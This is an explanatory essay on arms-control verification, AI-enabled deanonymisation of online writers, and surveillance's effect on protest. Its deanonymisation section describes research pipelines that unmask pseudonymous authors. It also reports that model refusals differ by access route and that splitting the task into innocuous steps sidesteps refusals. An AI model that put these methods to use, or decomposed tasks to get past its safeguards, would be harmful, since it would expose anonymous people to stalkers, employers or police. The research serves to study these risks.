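After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It had suspended the programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the obstruction involved places connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office hid weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting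 a coup. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered Saddam, and that this would have prevented the war. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support the first claim, but the second is less certain because a government already working to remove him might have found another reason to invade. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to continue indefinitely.

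Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, a friendly country that relied on a British promise of protection against Germany.

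The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows how a better inspection method can save a deal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to its own secret factories. It later designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile plant that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In the model's terms, the sensor kept *t* high while reducing what the inspectors learned.

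These cases show that governments knew about the problem and argued over it, but not how often it decided the outcome. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be willing to bargain. Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, adds that domestic political upheaval can make rivals more willing to agree.

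### The missile gap seen from orbit

The satellite photographs that helped disprove the supposed Soviet missile lead are the best-known case of exposure making a rivalry safer. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, in the US State Department's Office of the Historian collection, had considered three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under two of them, by the end of 1961 the Soviet Union could have had enough missiles to severely damage most American bomber bases in one salvo.

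A new *National Intelligence Estimate* in September 1961 made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Another estimate later that year found only four long-range missiles in place, all at one test site and on low alert, according to The American Prospect (1994). The United States, by contrast, could deliver more than 3,400 nuclear bombs. The September estimate was less comforting for Western Europe, because it confirmed that the Soviet Union had as many medium-range missiles as analysts had thought.

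The same satellite information that reduced the American fear of being attacked also made an American first strike look easier, because it showed how few Soviet missiles the strike would need to destroy. Documents at the National Security Archive show that during that year's crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed contingency planning for a limited nuclear strike on the few Soviet long-range missiles. Kaysen recognised the risks, and no attack followed. Counting an enemy's weapons became safer later in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union had many more missiles in reinforced silos and on submarines, and knowing their number no longer made it possible to destroy them all.

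### Agreeing not to blind the satellites

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers without using inspectors. Each government would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", a term the text left undefined but which mainly meant satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede checking through deliberate concealment. The ABM Treaty on missile defence, signed the same day, contained the same promises.

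The rule against concealment let both countries keep some things hidden. The agreement limited submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count in shipyards and ports, so the navies could still hide where their submarines patrolled. The rule also exempted existing building and repair practices, so a shipyard could keep the roof on a shed it had always used.

An American proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964, when checking it would have required inspectors on Soviet territory. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different result in 1972 mainly to better satellites. The negotiators also chose to limit launchers rather than missiles, because a satellite can see a silo more easily than its contents. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that the two countries observed the follow-up agreement, SALT II, in much the same way until 1986, although the US Senate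 never ratified it.

### Counting launchers that move

Mobile launchers are harder to limit, because a rival that could find them all in order to count them could also destroy them. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, avoided this problem by tracking each launcher's identity instead of its position.

Russia declared how many mobile launchers it had and the home base of each. It reported when a new one left the factory, moved to another base or was sent to be destroyed, but it didn't have to report when one went on patrol. If Russia declared 150 launchers, built 10 and destroyed 15, the list should show 145, wherever they were that day. To prove it had destroyed a launcher, Russia cut up the mechanism that raises the missile and left it where satellites could see it.

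Every launcher also carried a unique tag. American inspectors could visit bases at short notice, choose some launchers and compare their tags with the list. Any launcher without a valid tag broke the rules, so finding one would expose cheating. If one launcher in ten had no valid tag, a random check of 20 would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Russia could have kept illegal launchers away from the declared bases, but it would then have had to train their crews and repair the vehicles in secret.

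After the Americans announced an inspection, Russia had an hour before it had to lock down the base. Morić and Korda report that this was often long enough to move launchers out.

New START gave less protection to bombers, whose locations the two countries did report. Russia was telling the United States where its bombers were while Ukraine was attacking Russian air bases, apparently with American intelligence support. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes this as the final straw in Russia's decision to suspend its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Commercial satellites can photograph bombers parked in the open, so the reports may have revealed little more. But the complaint fits the model well, because Russia had accepted the reporting rules in peacetime and the war made the same information more dangerous to share.

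### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no treaty now limits American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, for the first time since 1972. The European Leadership Network lists other losses, including up to 18 inspections a year by each side, about 2,000 notifications a year and the ban on interfering with each other's satellites.

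The United States and Russia still have their satellites. A separate 1988 agreement requires them to notify each other of long-range missile launches, and they were still doing so in 2025. Satellites and other intelligence can probably detect a large build-up. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. It would be much harder to tell whether Russia had put a few extra warheads on existing missiles.

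Efforts to replace the treaty have made little progress toward agreement on limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that the United States proposed talks with several countries in February. By late September, the Kremlin was complaining that talks with Washington should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

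### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A treaty that limited warheads directly would require inspectors to tell a real one from a dummy. Measuring an object's radiation can distinguish the two, but detailed measurements would also reveal the warhead's design. New START avoided most of this problem by having inspectors count the covered bumps on the front of a missile. They used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects the host declared non-nuclear were not nuclear.

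An information barrier is a closed box that keeps inspectors from seeing the raw measurements. A detector inside measures the radiation, and a computer compares the result with agreed criteria, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The box then shows only a green or a red light. Either side could cheat if it built the box. The host could rig the light to turn green, and the inspectors could hide a recorder inside.

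In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test in *Nature* that never records the secret in the first place. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The test compares a warhead with a reference that both sides accept as real:

1. The inspectors choose the reference, perhaps from a missile on duty, where a country is unlikely to keep a fake.
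2. The host secretly prepares two identical sets of detectors, already loaded with the negative of a real warhead's image. If 300 neutrons should pass through the warhead and reach a certain spot, the host loads 700 there.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference and which goes behind the warhead they are checking.
4. The operators send neutrons through both objects, and the inspectors read the totals.

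If both objects are real, every spot shows a total of about 1,000 neutrons, so the inspectors see a blank image. A dummy that let 450 neutrons through at that spot would bring the total there to 1,150 and stand out. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, describes a version with photographic film, where the negative and the new image add up to flat grey.

The host could prepare a set of detectors to suit a dummy, but it would have to guess where the inspectors would put that set. If it guessed wrong, the reference would fail the test. The host would therefore have at most a one-in-two chance of cheating undetected in each round, and about one in 1,000 over ten rounds with fresh detectors.

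Random variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. Neutron counts vary by roughly their square root, so a count of 300 typically varies by about 17 and a count of 1,000 by about 32. If the host always loaded exactly 700, the total would vary by only about 17, and inspectors who repeated the test could work out the 300 from that variation. The host therefore has to vary the number it loads as well.

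*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the method in the laboratory, using detectors full of tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. But the test shows only that two objects match, so it can't find a warhead that nobody has declared. If the operators place a real warhead slightly out of line, the image will no longer be blank and may reveal part of the warhead's outline.

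Cryptography can also protect the records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a working prototype for tracking warheads. In such systems, a country first gives its rival a scrambled list of its warheads that the rival can't read and the country can't later change unnoticed. The country can then prove facts about the list, such as that the total is below a limit, without revealing where any warhead is. Inspectors would still have to check that the list matches the real warheads.

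### What AI changes

AI could let countries do more arms inspection from a distance. Morić and Korda propose that the inspected country open its silo doors and uncover its launchers when the other side's satellites pass over. Software would count the bombers in radar images, and sharper cameras would then read codes painted on the aircraft. Morić and Korda illustrate the counting step with radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, in which an algorithm picked out and classified the aircraft.

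The plan also covers warhead stores. The host could lay sand or metal chains across the access roads. A lorry that crossed them between satellite passes would leave marks that radar could detect later. This would reveal large movements better than small ones, and satellites still couldn't tell a nuclear warhead from a dummy.

Countries already accept a good deal of remote monitoring from international bodies. Uppsala University (2026) found that such bodies use it eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other. One reason may be that states trust a neutral inspector more. But the International Atomic Energy Agency also mostly monitors declared nuclear facilities rather than missile bases, so its cameras would expose fewer military secrets.

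Better satellites do not always avoid the dilemma. Coe and Vaynman suggest that such satellites help because a country can check its rival without asking to be let in. This worked for battleships and silos, which were hard to hide anyway, but it would not work for mobile launchers on patrol. Morić and Korda's plan is safer because it counts launchers at their bases and lets crews remove the markings before they leave.

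AI could also infer secrets from information that seemed harmless when a government agreed to share it. Morić and Korda argue that the physical limits of satellite cameras restrict what an inspection can reveal, which is true of a single image. But they also expect checks to improve as analysts learn how each base normally operates, and an attacker could use the same patterns to predict when launchers leave and which ones are under repair. Crews may keep the same habits for years, whereas a launcher's position is out of date within an hour.

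Inspections would also provide training data. Geist's case for deception depends on the finder having few verified examples of real launchers. A treaty that regularly displayed real launchers to satellites would supply hundreds of such examples, labelled by type and base. Old records may be useful too. The two countries exchanged roughly 24,000 notifications in New START's first 12 years, and software could search them for patterns that nobody looked for at the time.

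In the numerical example, suppose software made the same inspections a fifth more useful to an attacker, so that an attack was worth 12 + 24 × *t*. The monitor would then keep to the deal only if *t* was 75% or less. Keeping the builder to the deal would still require an 80% chance of detection, so a deal that had worked for years would fail even though neither country had changed its weapons or the inspections.

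Vaynman addressed this subject in the Belfer Center seminar *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. The evidence for the danger is still mostly indirect. In Iraq, spies, not software, exploited the inspections. Negotiators could reduce the risk by delaying reports, sharing totals instead of individual movements, or using cryptographic records. They could also agree to delete old data, but neither side could be sure that the other had kept no copies.

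## Anonymous writing online

Someone who writes under a pseudonym usually reveals a lot about themselves. Over two years they might mention a night shift at a hospital, a child starting school and a grudge against a new tram line. Each detail fits thousands of people, but very few people fit all three. Such writers stayed hidden because a skilled investigator needed hours to read hundreds of posts, pick out the useful remarks and look for a person who matched.

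American lawyers call this protection practical obscurity, meaning that a public fact is so hard to find that it stays effectively private. The EU's Court of Justice protected something similar in 2014, when it ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts, even though the notice was public.

AI has made the search much cheaper. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, a program that plans and carries out its own searches, which wrote dossiers on volunteers from sources anyone can query. It answered intrusive questions about them as well as professional investigators did, at one-eighteenth of the cost. A Chinese news report on the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), gives the costs as $16 and nearly $300. The agent worked out one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which abbreviated the street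 name and house number. The agent started with each volunteer's identity, so this was not deanonymisation, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person without having a name to start from.

### Linking records before language models

Researchers showed long ago that a few ordinary facts can identify a person. According to Latanya Sweeney, a postcode, a birth date and a gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans uniquely. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without names and matched them to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their method gave more weight to obscure films because fewer people rate them. Two accounts that rated the same handful of obscure films around the same dates probably belong to one person.

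*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) points out that earlier deanonymization methods needed data organized in tables. Forum posts are free-form text, so those methods could not identify most pseudonymous accounts.

Stylometry identifies the likely author of ordinary prose by comparing habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use words like "of" and "while" or how they build a sentence. A long-running series of academic contests tested whether software could tell that two texts had the same author, using collections from around 100 writers. Comparison on that scale is useful when there are a few suspects, but identifying someone on a large forum could mean comparing millions of users.

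In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could guess a writer's location, occupation and income from their posts with high accuracy. A guess like this narrows the search without finishing it. Suppose a model correctly infers that a writer lives in a city of 500,000, has a job held by one resident in 500 and belongs to an age group that includes one in five. If these traits are unrelated, about 200 people still fit:

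500,000 × 1/500 × 1/5 = 200

### An agent with a search engine

Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process of getting from a pseudonymous account to a name. Guesses about truly anonymous people can't be checked, so they mostly used people whose identities were known. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, usernames and personal websites but keeping details such as interests, employers and universities. An AI agent with web access then tried to recover each user's name.

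The team ran the same kind of test on two small groups from Reddit, a large collection of forums. The AI company Anthropic had also published partly redacted interviews in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. The team tried the agent on the interviews with the 33 who had talked about their past research.

| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
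| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Job seekers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

Recall here is the share of people found, and precision is the share of the names given that were right. In nearly all the other cases, the system gave no name.

The job seekers were harder to find because, without the obvious identifiers, many of them had left only generic remarks about software work. The interviewed scientists matter most, since they were the only people in the study whose identities someone had really tried to hide. The team had no answer key for them, so it judged the matches by hand. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify because they describe the same work in detail in papers under their own names. In an earlier attempt on the same interviews, the researcher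 Tianshi Li had identified six of 24.

Each search cost between $1 and $4, so running the agent on a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. A security service could easily afford that, while a stalker would usually need to search for only one person.

### Matching accounts in bulk

The agent relied on a commercial search engine, which made it hard to tell how much of its success came from the language model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for each person within a fixed set of candidates. It has four stages:

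1. A language model reads each account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the writer.
2. The system turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks out the candidates whose numbers are closest.
3. A language model compares the people on this shortlist and chooses one or none. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
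4. The system scores its confidence in each match and reports only those above a chosen threshold.

Raising the threshold produces fewer names, but each is more likely to be right, so the useful measure is recall at a fixed precision. At 99% precision, for example, the threshold is set so that 99 of every 100 reported names are right.

In the main test, the team started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An employer trying to find an employee's anonymous posts would also start with a known person. For comparison, the team adapted the Netflix method to use 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers.

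| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 45.1% figure is less reliable than it appears, because the paper's analysis of different pool sizes gives 33% for the same precision and number of candidates. Both figures are far higher than the older method's, but that method was designed for film ratings, so professional histories were a poor test of it.

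A second experiment was fairer to the older method. The team took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. Both methods had the same information, a list of films with estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the older method matched no users and the new one matched 2.8%, leaving most unmatched. Much of the new system's power seems to come from the personal details people mention in ordinary conversation, which film ratings don't contain.

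Adding candidates hurts less than one might expect. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to the results, where *N* is the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but nobody has measured either, and the trend may not hold that far beyond the data.

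### Ten wrong names and one right one

A very low error rate can still produce mostly wrong names. Suppose a matcher always recognises the true author and wrongly accepts only one stranger in 100,000. A security service runs it on a million people, one of whom wrote the post:

999,999 × 1/100,000 ≈ 10 wrong names

With the author, that makes about 11 names, so each person on the list has only a 9% chance of having written the post.

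A journalist who wants to unmask an official's secret account could not publish any of the 11 names, but could check all 11 people in an afternoon, which was impossible with a million. If the journalist knows from another source that the writer was in a particular town that week, and only one candidate in 100 was there, the expected number of wrong names falls from ten to 0.1. This reduction assumes that the matcher has not already used the same clue.

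An employer starts with a much smaller pool. In a firm with 5,000 staff, the same matcher would produce only 0.05 wrong names on average. If the firm is certain that one of its employees wrote the post, a single match is almost surely right. If it thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the writer works there, the match is right about two times in three:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.05) ≈ 67%

An employer who forgets the difference will sometimes dismiss the wrong person, and may never find out.

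A secret police force may not care which of 11 suspects wrote a post. It can question them all, and ten will suffer for something they didn't write. Doing this for 1,000 posts would produce about 10,000 wrong names. Such errors might even suit the police, because even careful people would then have reason to keep quiet, which would affect protest.

The true author may also be missing from the pool altogether, as happens when the writer has no account on the other site. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that the writer is in the pool. If the writer is there, the matcher gives the right name with probability *c* and a wrong one with probability *w*. If not, it still names somebody with probability *f*. Then

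precision = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + *pw* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In an invented example, a matcher correctly names 50% of the writers who are in its pool of candidates. It gives a wrong name to 2% of them and to 2% of the writers who aren't in the pool. If every writer is in the pool, 96% of the names it gives are right. With the same matcher, that figure falls to 71% if one writer in ten is in the pool, and to 20% if one in 100 is.

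The paper reports that the system could still find at least 9% of the findable writers at 90% precision even if only one writer in 10,000 had a match. That claim needs caution because, by the formula, *f* would have to be about one in a million, and the test included only about 5,000 writers without a match, far too few to measure such a rate. Presumably the threshold was so high that the system named nobody for any of them. But that result would also be unsurprising if *f* were one in 10,000, in which case precision would be about 8%.

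### How far the results carry over

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn are not hiding, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that they may therefore have overestimated recall, the share of people their system correctly identifies. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be no higher for an average person if the system is well calibrated.

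Even if that is right, precision would suffer. At 45% recall and 99% precision, the system wrongly names someone in about 0.46% of searches. If careful writers were so much harder to find that recall fell to 1%, with the same rate of mistakes, precision would be

1 ÷ (1 + 0.46) ≈ 68%

The rate of mistakes might rise too, since a vague profile fits more people and a model may settle on a plausible lookalike.

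The models may also have simply memorised the answers, since their training data probably included Hacker News, where these users had posted the links. Lermen and colleagues reply that memory alone cannot explain the results, because their system did better when the models reasoned for longer. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that longer reasoning also helps a model recall people it only partly remembers. On Reddit accounts that the model rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest.

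### Naming the author of a single text

In a different test from the earlier experiments, Desai and colleagues gave models one text and asked who wrote it, without providing web access, a list of suspects or writing samples. The models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 performed best.

An AI model correctly named the reviewer in 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. With the conference's published list of reviewers, which a rejected author could also use, the model got 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews right.

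It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, identified 17%. Because a username is usually a pseudonym, this links an unsigned text only to an account. Identifying the account's owner would still require a method like Lermen's.

Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. On the public texts, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were correct. Someone who acted only on those answers would make far fewer mistakes than the overall accuracy suggests.

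The model's success depended mostly on how much of a person's writing it had seen. It rated its familiarity with each ICML reviewer from 0 to 3, and identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. So the method is a much greater threat to novelists, academics and prolific forum users than to a nurse who has never published anything and writes one angry post about a hospital. A search that starts with a staff list is a greater risk for the nurse.

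### Ways to stay hidden

Rewriting a text with AI removes some of the writing habits that can identify its author. Desai and colleagues asked a model to disguise the style of each text while keeping its content, then tried to identify the author again. Accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% on a set of private reviews, and Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 17% to 10%. Rewriting protected well-known authors much less. Of 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, it correctly attributed 32 before the rewrite and 27 or 28 afterwards.

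Disguising the writing style also leaves the facts in place, and Lermen's system mainly uses those facts. The hospital worker would also have to remove mentions of the night shift, the school and the tram line. That may be fine for a political opinion, but a whistleblower often needs such details to be believed.

Having AI write the whole text may hide the author's identity better. Models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the public journal reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written. The comparison is rough, because the models were prompted to name a human author and reviewers who leave the writing to AI may be less well known.

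Separate accounts help conceal a writer's identity if their contents don't overlap much. In the film experiment, at 90% precision, the system linked 3% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more of the same films. None of these users was trying to keep two identities apart, and someone who was would probably be harder to link.

People who start again under a new name can sometimes be linked to their old account. Lermen and colleagues split each of thousands of Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later account, leaving out a year of comments in between. They searched for each person among 10,000 candidates. At 99% precision, their system matched about a third of the pairs, because people keep their jobs, towns and hobbies for years.

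Posting less gives either method less material. In Desai's tests, Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 13% for those with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. But posting less protects only future writing, because deleting old posts from a website doesn't remove them from copies that other people have made or from models already trained on them.

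Websites could make bulk copying harder. Lermen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast outsiders can download user data, improving detection of automated copying and restricting bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. Such limits should hinder an outsider who wants to match every account on a site, but the team built one of its own datasets from archives of Reddit comments that were already circulating publicly. Limits would do little against someone who needs only a search engine to find one person, and nothing against a government that can demand the data from the website.

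AI companies could also have their models refuse to identify authors. How often a model refuses now depends heavily on how a person reaches it. When Desai and colleagues submitted 1,258 Reddit comments to Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it gave no answer for 323 of them, or 26%. Through the interface that software developers use, it gave no answer for only 14, or about 1%. So refusing more often is technically possible, at least when a model is asked directly who wrote a text.

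Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a system like theirs, because it splits the job into summarising, searching and ranking, which each look like ordinary office work. Refusals may work better against the single-text method. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only openly downloadable model in Desai's authorship tests, identified 5% of the ICML reviewers, compared with 55% for Fable 5.2. For now, anyone who wants the better result has to use a company's model, and the company can make it refuse. That will change if downloadable models catch up, because their users can remove the refusals.

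Forgeries might also give writers some protection. Desai and colleagues prompted Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. They tested 166 accounts that were very familiar to the model and that it had already identified from real comments. For 45% of these accounts, it mistook at least one of its own imitations for the real person's writing. If such forgeries became common, an accused writer could plausibly claim that a post was forged. That defence might persuade a court or a newspaper, but it wouldn't help much against police who were willing to arrest ten innocent people. Someone could also imitate an innocent person's writing to make them a suspect.

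## Protest, secret ballots and hidden opinion

Most people who dislike their government never post about it, even anonymously. They keep their opinion to themselves or claim to hold the approved one. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. When many people do this, nobody knows how many others agree with them.

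Kuran's *Now out of Never* uses this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. East Europeans had misled one another about whether an uprising could succeed by hiding their dislike of the existing order, and governments they despised looked invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition could grow explosively. *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere* (Appel, 2011) quotes an older paper by Kuran, which argues that a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can be enough to start this growth. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in a published interview that people dislike hiding their views. They therefore have a reason to stop as soon as it seems safe.

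The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one. A quiet country may be full of hidden opponents or of people who are fairly content, and it is hard to tell which from outside. After a government falls, people also have a reason to exaggerate how long they opposed it.

### Ten people with different thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how small differences between people can decide whether a crowd forms. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks.

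Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9, one at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still protests, but nobody else will join a crowd of one, so the protest ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, a difference that a survey of discontent would hardly detect. Yet the group is still close to an uprising. If a visitor joins the lone protester, the two people with thresholds of 2 will follow, and then so will everyone else.

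The example also shows how much the police gain by identifying the right person. In the original group, arresting the person with a threshold of 1 leaves only one protester, while arresting the person with a threshold of 9 reduces the crowd from ten to nine.

A higher risk of identification raises thresholds. Suppose the police can arrest ten people at any protest, picked at random, and can't trace anyone who gets home. Someone who will accept a 5% risk of arrest joins once the crowd, *n*, is large enough:

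10 ÷ *n* ≤ 5%, so *n* ≥ 200

Suppose someone will join a protest only if the risk of punishment is 5% or less. If the police can arrest 20 people, this person waits for a crowd of 400. But if facial recognition lets the police identify and punish 30% of any crowd afterwards, the risk is 30% whether 200 people attend or 200,000, and this person never joins. In practice, large crowds would probably still offer some safety, because few governments could jail 60,000 people, but fining them or barring them from public jobs would be much easier.

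### Names and numbers

Identifying individual dissenters deters protest, but revealing how many people share their views can trigger it. AI can do either, so its effect on protest depends partly on who has the information.

Governments can usually identify individual opponents more easily than they can learn how many people oppose them. They hold identity photographs, and many can demand records from phone companies. In Kazakhstan, people have to register their SIM cards with an identity document. A government that rigs elections and punishes critics has a harder time measuring opposition because it deprives itself of honest answers. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) calls this an information dilemma. A government that doesn't know what people think can't tell which opponents to buy off and which to repress.

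AI might ease this dilemma by estimating opinion from private messages and other records. A government that kept the estimate secret could make concessions or arrest organisers before the public learned how weak the government's support was. If an exile newspaper published the same estimate, people might take to the streets, but only if they believed it and expected others to have read it too. Someone who will protest only alongside 200 others has to be confident that they will come. A crowd in the main square is more convincing than a published estimate, because everyone there can see the others and knows they have taken a risk.

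### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database built from news reports. They also searched about 3 million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition firms. This let them compare unrest and purchases quarter by quarter in each prefecture, an administrative area below a province.

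When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, security agencies' purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. After buying the software, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs.

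This pattern makes it hard to tell whether the software works. If the police buy it where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police can't control. They predicted how much unrest the day's local weather would encourage, using 18 weather measurements and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that favors protest had less effect in places that already had more facial recognition.

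An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition software reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, but this estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error running from roughly no reduction to about half. A similar increase in a combined measure of software and cameras reduced the effect by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that the effect comes from police use, and not simply from better government in the places that buy new technology. Past unrest didn't explain the result either. But although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so prefectures that bought the software may have recruited informers or tightened censorship at the same time.

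*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, covers far more protests (136,330). It used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from across China. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and may have moved some of it a few streets away. The study's explanation is that facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows, much like arresting the person with a threshold of 1. The city-level finding is a correlation, but it is consistent with Beraja and colleagues' finding that cameras do little without software to identify the people they film.

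### Keeping quiet under surveillance

Surveillance can also suppress dissent without arrests if people censor themselves. In November 2023, Karpa asked 5,025 people in Kazakhstan sensitive political questions. Some first read a reminder that the government might be able to see their online activity. Others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither message.

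The reminder reduced the share of sensitive questions that people answered by 3.3 percentage points. The drop was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and only 0.9 among the rest, perhaps because well-informed people know better which subjects are dangerous. The promise of confidentiality had no detectable effect. Encryption may do little for free speech if people don't believe it protects them.

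Three points is a small difference, but Karpa measured only the effect of a reminder. The control group lived under the same government, which in 2019 had briefly forced people to install a certificate that could decrypt their web traffic. Many people in the control group may therefore have already been censoring themselves.

Silence also distorts opinion polls. Suppose 60 people in 100 support a government and 40 oppose it. If three opponents refuse to answer, the poll shows 62% support. If 20 refuse, it shows 75%, and if those 20 claim to be supporters instead, it shows 80%. Opponents who see these inflated results have more reason to feel alone.

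The same caution can affect what people read, even in democracies. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a sudden fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after June 2013, when news reports revealed the extent of American online surveillance. Its mathematical model predicts that, all else being equal, Russia's newer internet controls will cause more self-censorship than China's because they allow deeper surveillance.

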